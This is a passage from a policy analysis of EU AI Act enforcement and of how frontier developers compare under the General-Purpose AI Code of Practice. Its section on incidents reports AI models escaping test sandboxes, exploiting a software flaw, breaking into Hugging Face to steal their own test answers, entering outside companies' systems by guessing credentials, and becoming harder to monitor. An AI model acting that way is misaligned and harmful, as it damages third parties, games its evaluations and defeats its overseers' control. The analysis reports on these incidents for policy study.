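The dates also help separate European influence from Californian influence. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, more than two months after the Code came out. A company that changed its framework in between did not yet have a duty under Californian law, though it could anticipate one. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold in September 2025, and California's law doesn't cover manipulation, so this is better evidence of European influence than most of what companies published in 2026.

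xAI's frameworks separate the two influences unusually well, because the company added California's definition of catastrophic risk just before SB 53 took effect and the Code's four risks only six months later. Meta is harder to judge. Both the Code and SB 53 appeared between its two frameworks, and the wording of the second points both ways.

Mistral would make a useful comparison because it is probably subject to only one of the two sets of rules. It signed the Code, but Schwab and colleagues put its models below 10^26 operations, so SB 53 should not apply to it. If Mistral had adopted the same new tests as the American developers since July 2025, California's law could not be the direct cause. But that law also doesn't require Mistral to publish its framework, so the evidence may be available only to the AI Office.

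Such comparisons will become harder from January 2027, when New York's law takes effect, and harder again when the Illinois audits begin a year later. In June 2026, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft federal law that would impose much the same core duties as the state laws and override state laws on AI development for three years. If it passed, companies would have another reason to keep the practices they now share, which would complicate the comparisons further.

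## The first months of EU enforcement

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Bradford's theory depends on such powers, because companies have little reason to follow a large market's rules if there is no penalty for breaking them. By early December, the Commission had announced no fines, but it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies and was reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

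### What the Commission can do

The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a developer to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

Requests for information are the mildest of these measures. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing to answer.

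The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits meet at a turnover of €500 million, so for smaller developers the ceiling is €15 million, which may be far more than 3% of what they earn. Meta's annual results put its revenue for 2025 at about $201 billion. Its ceiling is therefore

0.03 × $201 billion ≈ $6 billion

Even a small chance of such a fine could change what a company does. If thorough independent evaluation cost Meta $30 million a year (an invented figure), a 1 in 200 chance each year of the maximum fine would be enough to justify it. If Meta expected a fine of only a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be 1 in 20.

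Losing the European market could cost a developer more than a fine. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer can reply that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and switched to another. Since the leading developers replace their models every few months, an order against one model could soon be out of date.

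The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice". The AI Office held these dialogues before August, and the Commission planned to continue them after 2 August and to use its formal powers where dialogue wasn't sufficient.

### The first requests

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. In Mätzler's account, when the office sent its requests on 24 August, it expected developers to have already checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way. If that wording reflects the office's view, the Code is already the benchmark for companies that refused to sign it.

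Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, Virkkunen added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

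OpenAI's and Meta's public frameworks are loosely worded on independent evaluation. The regulator's detailed questions about outside evaluators make it harder for developers to rely on such wording, whether or not they signed the Code.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers had published very little or nothing about their data.

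The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. It puts the number of companies that received any request at "more than 30", while Euractiv gives that figure for the copyright questions. It is therefore unclear how many developers had to answer the safety questions.

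### The incidents

By the time the requests went out, several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reported that the models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their own test. Anthropic said the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that were supposed to keep them away from real systems.

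In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not report the incident, although the Act required it to. The Commission could not yet enforce that duty in May, but OpenAI had also committed to report serious incidents when it signed the Code of Practice. This is the most specific publicly known failure by a signatory.

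OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as retold by The Next Web. The Commission had asked both companies for information by 9 October, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026) from the German news agency dpa-AFX. That day, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting about loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, and whether people can still monitor the newest models.

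According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security afterwards. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month. The Next Web reported two days later that the decision could slip to January (*EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports*, 2026). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A formal investigation would be the first under these rules, but it would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

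### Whether the Act covers testing

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a company places something on the market. He said there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Euronews (2026) reported that developers were already contesting in July whether the rules apply before a launch.

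The Commission replies that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources argued more narrowly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The Act gives the Commission some support. The duty to notify it about a model with systemic risk can arise well before release, so the legislators clearly meant some duties to start early. The exemption for research also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, so applying it to a model that escaped by accident would stretch its meaning.

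The Commission would probably have a stronger case with models already on sale. An escape during a test is evidence of what a model can do and of how well its developer controls it. If the developer sells that model or a closely related one in the EU, its risk assessment has to take the escape into account, even if the test was exempt. This argument would not apply to a model that never reaches the EU market.

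Pandit suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. Under the safety chapter, signatories are also supposed to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, so the chapter anticipated this kind of problem. But the Commission has always maintained that the Code does not extend anyone's legal duties. If a court decided that the Act doesn't cover testing, a signatory that broke a promise about its tests might face no penalty.

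The answer matters for trading up because a developer can't run a separate European version of an internal test. If the Act requires developers to contain their models during development, the precautions protect organisations everywhere, including American companies whose systems the models might enter. If the exemption applies, one of the parts of European law most likely to affect conduct abroad has no force until a model goes on sale.

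### Whether signatories get lighter treatment

To encourage companies to sign, the Commission had promised in a notice reproduced by EUbusiness that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with developers, "in particular" those that adhered to the Code. It had also warned that developers that did not sign might receive more requests for information.

Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv offers some support for the idea that developers who cooperate face fewer formal demands. She said the Commission did not send the August requests to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She didn't say that those developers had signed the Code, though, and any developer can talk to the AI Office.

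OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies publicly linked to the incident inquiries, both signed the whole Code, so signing has not protected them from formal questions. But this doesn't show that the promise was empty, since the Commission had an obvious reason to question them that was unrelated to their signatures.

A fairer comparison would be with other companies whose models did something similar. Google, a signatory, said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the test. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that Meta, which did not sign, also had a hacking incident. Neither company appears in the reports about the October requests. If the Commission was lenient, both a signatory and a non-signatory benefited. But it may have questioned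 them too, because it doesn't publish the names of the companies it questions.

The same secrecy makes it impossible to say whether Meta received one of the August requests. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked. Meta had published its training summaries, so it would have received the copyright questions only if it had failed to answer informal ones. None of the reports names xAI as a recipient or rules it out.

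Borak reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some may be Chinese, but Asia also has developers in South Korea and Japan, and no Chinese company has confirmed receiving a request. Whether any were Chinese is important because no Chinese developer was among the Code's first signatories. If the AI Office enforced the Act only against American companies, developers elsewhere could keep selling in Europe without the same costs, and the signatories would have good reason to complain.

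### The AI Office's capacity

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU could enforce its rules on advanced models, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the systemic-risk threshold in 2025. The safety unit has little more than one person for each of those, and developers have released many more models since.

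The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to help the office, with a focus on general-purpose AI. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser who specialises in verifying and controlling AI systems, and sought contractors to evaluate the safety of AI agents. The office now accepts complaints, reports from whistleblowers, and information from firms that build on other companies' models, and these could help it find problems that developers don't report.

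Experts are of limited use without access to the models. Euronews reported in July that leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had preferred to have the UK AI Security Institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. Their preference is understandable, since showing a regulator their worst results may give it evidence against them. The AI Office has been able to demand access since August, but the UK institute has had longer to learn how to use such access.

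In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter calling for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary of their main demands, they want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to be able to check what developers report about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties now depend on the companies' own declarations.

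The second demand is probably more important. The safety chapter leaves companies to judge their own risks, so a regulator that can't repeat their tests can check only whether the paperwork is complete and consistent. A company could then satisfy the regulator by writing better reports, which would look like trading up without making any model safer.

The parliamentarian Brando Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs, but the Commission must give it political backing, resources and expertise. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, has argued that information requests alone are not enough to enforce the Act. Both want stricter enforcement, but the early record supports them on this point, since nothing the Commission has publicly done so far would place much of a burden on a large developer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*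 argues that the office's choices in these first months will shape whether developers treat the Code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

### Pressure from Washington

The American government has opposed European technology rules for reasons that go beyond AI. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had sent a letter objecting to the draft Code. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The tariff threat and the entry ban mainly concerned taxes and online platforms, but they showed that enforcing a technology law against American companies could bring retaliation.

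Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggests that the new powers could add to the tension between the Commission and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That tension did not stop the Commission from questioning American companies within a month of gaining its powers. It may still affect whether the Commission opens investigations or imposes fines, which would be much more provocative than a questionnaire.

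Europe also depends on American models. When Anthropic cut access to two models under the US security order of June 2026, Virkkunen said Europe was "not a security risk" and called for cooperation, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). If the Commission removed a leading model from the European market, it would hurt both the developer and the European companies and cyber agencies that use the model. Developers know this, so they may doubt that the Commission would use its strongest power.

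Washington's position could change. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for global AI rules after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but expected it to take time.

### The AI Omnibus

The EU has meanwhile postponed parts of the Act itself through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the new dates alongside the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not delay.

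The European companies that asked the Commission to "stop the clock" in July 2025 therefore got much of what they wanted, but the developers of frontier models got no similar reprieve. According to the European Commission, the amendments also ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent. This could matter for xAI, given the inquiries into images made with its tools.

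The delay to the high-risk rules matters more for the wider Brussels effect than for the Code. Siegmann and Anderljung expected these rules to be among those most likely to spread through large American companies, but those companies don't have to follow them even in Europe until December 2027. A company that expects another postponement has a reason to wait before redesigning its products.

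## The developers compared

If signing the Code changes how a developer behaves, the signatories should be ahead of the companies that refused, and by more than they were before July 2025. Several research groups have scored many developers on the same criteria, but they did so for other purposes, and most of their evidence dates from before the Code or the months just after it. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what kind of company signed than of the effect of signing.

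### Conduct before the Code

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting their parameters and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept its commitments.

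OpenAI met 83% of the indicators, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Amazon and Meta tied at 67%, well above the average of 53%. xAI had not made the commitments. Six months before the Code came out, Meta had therefore met as many indicators as Amazon, which later signed the whole Code, and only two fewer than Microsoft.

Meta was the only one of these six to score zero on protecting model parameters. That score matters less because anyone could download Meta's best model at the time. Wang and colleagues also counted only published evidence, so a company that kept good security measures secret would lose points. Their two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers.

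### What the safety frameworks promised

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the frameworks that 12 companies had published after the Seoul summit. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them.

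Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%. Meta scored 21%, more than Google (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each) and xAI (16%). Cohere, a Canadian company that signed the whole Code, came last with 8%. The seven signatories in the group, counting xAI, averaged 21%, against 16% for the other five companies. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole gap, since the signatories also averaged 16% without them.

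These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that a company "may" do something. A different method can reverse the order. AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as safety research and model documentation, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%.

The scores also give some idea of how much of what the Code's safety chapter requires was new, since most of these frameworks predate any serious effort to follow it. Signatories must look for risks beyond the four the chapter names, but no company scored above 10% for having a way to find new kinds of risk. Signatories must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and every company scored below 25% on that. They must estimate how probable and how severe each harm would be, and no company had published such estimates. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete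 scenarios of how harm could happen, which the chapter also requires.

This supports CSET's view that the chapter went well beyond existing practice, at least in written commitments. Even OpenAI and Anthropic promised more by signing than they had before. But the AI Office's copy of a framework may include material missing from the public version.

### Transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering what went into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Eight of the companies had signed at least part of the Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI. On average, they scored 11.2 points higher than the five that had not signed (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney), mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies.

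The table puts these results beside the two earlier studies.

| Developer | Signed the Code | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Transparency out of 100, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All | 83% | 33% | 35 |
| Anthropic | All | 80% | 34% | 46 |
| Google | All | 77% | 20% | 41 |
| Microsoft | All | 73% | 18% | Declined to take part |
| Amazon | All | 67% | 18% | 39 |
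| xAI | Safety chapter | Not covered | 16% | 14 |
| Meta | No | 67% | 21% | 31 |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | No | Not covered | None published | 29 on average |

The signatories' lead in transparency depends on IBM, which scored 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses and scored 72. Neither company is in the table. Without them, the remaining six signatories average about 32, slightly less than the non-signatories' 34. If the eight signatures were assigned at random among the 13 companies, the signatories would lead by 11.2 points or more about 23% of the time.

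Wan and colleagues don't attribute the gap to the Code either. The participating companies had chosen their models in May 2025 and mostly written their reports by the end of June, before the Code was final. The researchers think the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed, but that it had affected what they disclosed, and they give Google's new threshold for harmful manipulation as the example. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code, so he had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

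Mistral fits least well with the expectation that signatories will be open. It is the only company in the index based in the EU, and it signed the whole Code. Yet it scored 18, down from 55 a year earlier, and earned no points on the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs. xAI's score of 14 may understate its openness a little, because xAI left its report to the index's researchers, and companies that wrote their own, as Meta did, scored about twice as much.

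A later study found an even smaller gap. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, Germany's state-owned security printer, evaluated 39 models for use in German public administration. The evaluation included 21 questions about how well each developer had documented its model, worth up to 42 points in total. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the others 26.3.

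The signatories scored higher than the other developers on how customers should use a model (63% of the available points against 47%), but lower on training data (45% against 51%) and on computing power and energy (6% against 17%). Dalerci and colleagues attribute these differences to the make-up of the two groups. The signatories in the sample mostly sell access to their models and need usage policies to control what customers do. Many of the others publish their models' parameters, with documentation that covers more of how they built the models.

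The sample is also poorly suited to testing the Code. It includes no models from Anthropic, Amazon or xAI, and several, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, are older than the Code. Two of Meta's small Llama models scored 31, the same as the best-documented models from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft.

Apertus, a Swiss model designed to comply with the AI Act, had the highest score, 38. Switzerland is outside the EU, and the model's developer, Swiss AI, is not on the list of signatories. Apertus is better evidence of the Act's reach than the 1.3-point gap, although a publicly minded research project has other reasons to be open.

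The public summaries of training data are a more direct test, because the Act requires them from both signatories and non-signatories. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for these summaries in March 2026, seven months after the duty began. They found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They assessed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and only the one for Microsoft's Phi model failed. The summaries from Hugging Face and Swiss AI passed, so small teams could evidently produce adequate ones.

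Meta published its summary for Muse Spark a month later. Three companies that had signed some or all of the Code were slower to meet a basic legal duty than Meta, which had refused to sign. Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the three were taking advantage of the year without enforcement. They may have published summaries since, but signing did not make them publish on time.

### Companies that cite the Act

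The broadest evidence for a Brussels effect comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on how 2,973 companies around the world govern their use of AI. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 13% had a formal AI governance framework and that 53% of those frameworks referred to the Act. Of the companies that referred to it, 47% were headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation calls this a visible Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

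Multiplying the percentages gives a more modest picture:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

About 96 companies outside the EU cite the Act. They make up 3% of the sample and 47% of the companies that cite it. Whether 47% is high depends on how many of the companies surveyed are outside the EU, which Hajdari doesn't report. If 80% are, about 18% of the EU companies cite the Act and only 4% of the others do, which would make its influence look mainly European.

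Citing a law is also much easier than changing a practice. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as board oversight. But only 12.4% of all companies in the data require a person to review individual decisions made by AI, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a Brussels Times opinion article on the same data, argues that the Act may become a global default but concedes that mentions in company policies are not the real test.

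The Foundation's report names Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI as companies that aligned with parts of the Code to keep their access to the European market. That motive is plausible, but counting citations can't confirm it.

### Chinese developers

Chinese developers make a useful comparison group because European companies use their models, but no Chinese developer has signed the Code. None appears on the European Commission's September 2026 list of signatories, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names Chinese companies alongside Meta as the notable absentees. Among the companies in the transparency index, those from outside Europe and the United States (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Israel's AI21 Labs) had not signed either. The full list of signatories does include a company from outside those regions, Canada's Cohere.

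European demand for Chinese models is growing. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese business news article on the EU's "conditional need" for these models, reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its product management software. Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to a DeepSeek model. European buyers also like models they can run on their own hardware, especially since the American export order of June 2026 briefly cut them off from Anthropic's best model. Hodge's *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (2026) reports that regulators worry companies are taking on serious risks, sometimes without knowing that their open-source software relies on Chinese AI.

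Chinese developers have reached the European market without signing. DeepSeek may earn nothing when a European firm downloads one of its models and runs it on the firm's own computers, and an EU order could hardly recall those copies. The European market therefore gives such a developer little incentive to follow EU rules, even if its models are popular.

Alibaba has more at stake because it sells cloud services to companies like Siemens. It has not signed the code, which suggests that European revenue alone is not enough to make a company sign.

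Alibaba may still be complying with the Act in other ways, and some Chinese models may fall outside the Act's strictest tier. The Huxiu article treats every frontier Chinese model with at least 70 billion parameters as posing systemic risk, but the Act's presumption depends on the computing power used for training. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 operations, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to Muse Spark.

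There is little public evidence that Chinese developers have adapted to Europe. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither published nor promised a safety framework. Three other Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised frameworks at the Seoul summit but did not publish them. However, Mistral broke the same promise and still signed the Code.

Chinese government policy may be part of the reason. Huxiu suggests that a developer that signs to expand in Europe could run into Chinese limits on exporting frontier model parameters. Chinese model developers also did not sign the EU's second code, on AI-generated content; the article names Lenovo as that code's only Chinese-owned signatory. Since they avoided both codes, their reasons probably have little to do with the specific commitments in the General-Purpose AI Code.

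Developers outside the Code also make compliance more expensive for everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung described a joint move to a stricter standard, which is harder when European customers can switch to a much cheaper model from one of these developers.

### Rival explanations

Besides the attraction of the European market, at least five factors could explain which developers signed. Each fits some developers but fits at least one badly.

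Companies may have signed the Code because they already followed most of it. The four that had best kept their White House commitments all signed, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have no safety frameworks, did not. But Amazon and Meta had the same record on those commitments, and Amazon signed while Meta did not. xAI fits this explanation worst, because it signed the safety chapter when it had only a rough draft of a framework.

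**European business customers.** A company that sells to businesses can use the Code to reassure them. Wan and colleagues classify developers by whether they sell mainly to businesses, mainly to consumers, or to both. Three of the four business-focused companies had signed, as had five of the seven with both kinds of customer, counting xAI. Neither of the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, had signed. This explanation fits the seven American developers better than the others do, although xAI declined the transparency chapter, which business customers would find most useful. Alibaba fits worst, since it did not sign even though it is a large cloud company with important European clients, much like Amazon.

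Copyright exposure explains only some of the companies' decisions about the copyright chapter. xAI and Meta avoided it, as you would expect of companies with the most to fear from copyright holders. Anthropic fits this explanation worst, because it signed the chapter in the same year that it settled a lawsuit by book authors for $1.5 billion. OpenAI, which also signed and lost the German case over song lyrics, fits almost as badly.

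**Open release.** The Code is awkward for a company that lets anyone download its models. Only one of the five companies in the transparency index with an open flagship model had signed, compared with seven of the eight with closed ones. If signatures were random, a split at least this lopsided in this direction would occur only about 3% of the time. But three of the four open developers that did not sign are Chinese or Israeli, so location could explain the pattern just as well. IBM is the clearest exception to the openness explanation, since it has an open model but signed the full Code, and it has the highest transparency score in the index's history. Openness also doesn't explain why Meta has kept refusing to sign since it closed its best models.

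Political support from Washington can't explain why Meta alone refused outright, because all seven American developers could expect that support if they defied Brussels. Google is the strongest counterexample, since it publicly made several of the same complaints as Meta and then signed all three chapters. According to Huxiu, Meta signed the EU's code on AI-generated content, which would be odd if it rejected European codes on principle.

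### What so few firms can show

Meta was the only one of the seven American developers to refuse the whole Code, so anything unique to Meta could seem to explain the refusal. Meta owns social networks, had an open flagship model in July 2025, and was in a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Comparing seven companies can't establish which of these mattered. Meta isn't clearly last on any measure in the table above, and even if it were, it would rank last on an unrelated measure one time in seven by chance.

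Larger samples help less than their size suggests. The 39 models in the German study come from 13 developers, only four of which had signed, and Google made one decision no matter how many of its models are counted. Testing several explanations also makes a chance match more likely. If someone tests five unrelated explanations on the same companies, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will match as well as open release did, even if none of them is true.

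Signatories may also have differed from other companies long before the Code. Among companies that joined the White House commitments, for example, the seven in the first round later scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight in the second. Wang and colleagues think the first group's business practices probably fitted the commitments better to begin with. Treating the gap as the effect of joining early would therefore be badly misleading.

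A better method compares changes. Suppose signatories rise from 60 to 70 on some measure while other companies rise from 50 to 58 (the numbers are invented). The gap at the end is 12 points, but the signatories improved by only 2 points more:

(70 − 60) − (58 − 50) = 2

No study has yet done this for the Code. The transparency index comes closest, since it covers several years, but its researchers replaced more than half the indicators in 2025. Companies' scores were already moving in different directions before the Code could have had much effect. Among the signatories, IBM gained 31 points between 2024 and 2025, while Mistral lost 37. Meta, which did not sign, lost 29.

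Even with good data on changes, comparing signatories with non-signatories would probably understate Europe's influence. The comparison treats non-signatories as unaffected, but the AI Act binds them too, and Meta seems to have borrowed wording from the Code. If European rules improved both groups equally, the estimated effect would be zero. California's law would also improve both groups.

Signing also does not mean the same thing for every company. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Code gives developers considerable discretion in how they comply. Anthropic has risk tiers for manipulation and OpenAI has none, yet both count as full signatories, so an average across signatories hides some of the most important differences.

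The training-data summaries may be the best chance of a clearer answer. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the Commission's template, and they expect disclosure to improve because of the Act. If OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish fuller summaries now that the Commission can fine them, that will be evidence that the law and its penalties improve disclosure, but not that signing the Code does.

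### The predictions for each developer

The table applies the seven numbered predictions about trading up and selective compliance to the seven developers. "Supported" means most of the public evidence fits the prediction, even if something other than the Code may be the cause. A dash marks predictions about signatories, which can't apply to Meta.

On the first prediction, OpenAI failed to report an incident to the Commission, and OpenAI, Google and xAI were late with their training-data summaries. Meta's mark is based on its public duties because its safety measures are harder to check. On the fourth prediction, Anthropic supports similar American laws, but it already did before signing the Code. OpenAI, Google and xAI are marked "contradicted" because the Future of Life Institute found a mismatch between their leaders' statements and their stance on legislation.

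Google and xAI count against the fifth prediction because both added safeguards against manipulation to their frameworks after signing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google count against the sixth because they accepted the copyright chapter despite lawsuits or public objections. Meta refused every chapter, so its choice doesn't reveal which one it considered most burdensome. Meta's mark on the seventh prediction covers only the models it has released since August 2025. For the earlier Llama licences, the mark would be "supported".

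Microsoft is "unknown" throughout. It signed everything, explained little and declined to take part in the transparency index.

| Prediction | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meets the Act's duties, signed or not | Contradicted | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted | Supported |
| 2. Signatory uses the same practices outside the EU | Supported | Supported | Supported | Unknown | Unknown | Supported | — |
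| 3. Rules on training and the model travel further than rules on documents | Supported | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown |
| 4. Supports similar law at home, or stops opposing it | Contradicted | Supported | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown |
| 5. Signs up to what it already does and changes little | Supported | Supported | Contradicted | Unknown | Supported | Contradicted | — |
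| 6. Refuses the chapters that would cost it most | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Supported | Unknown |
| 7. Splits its products for the EU where it can | Unknown | Contradicted | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Contradicted |
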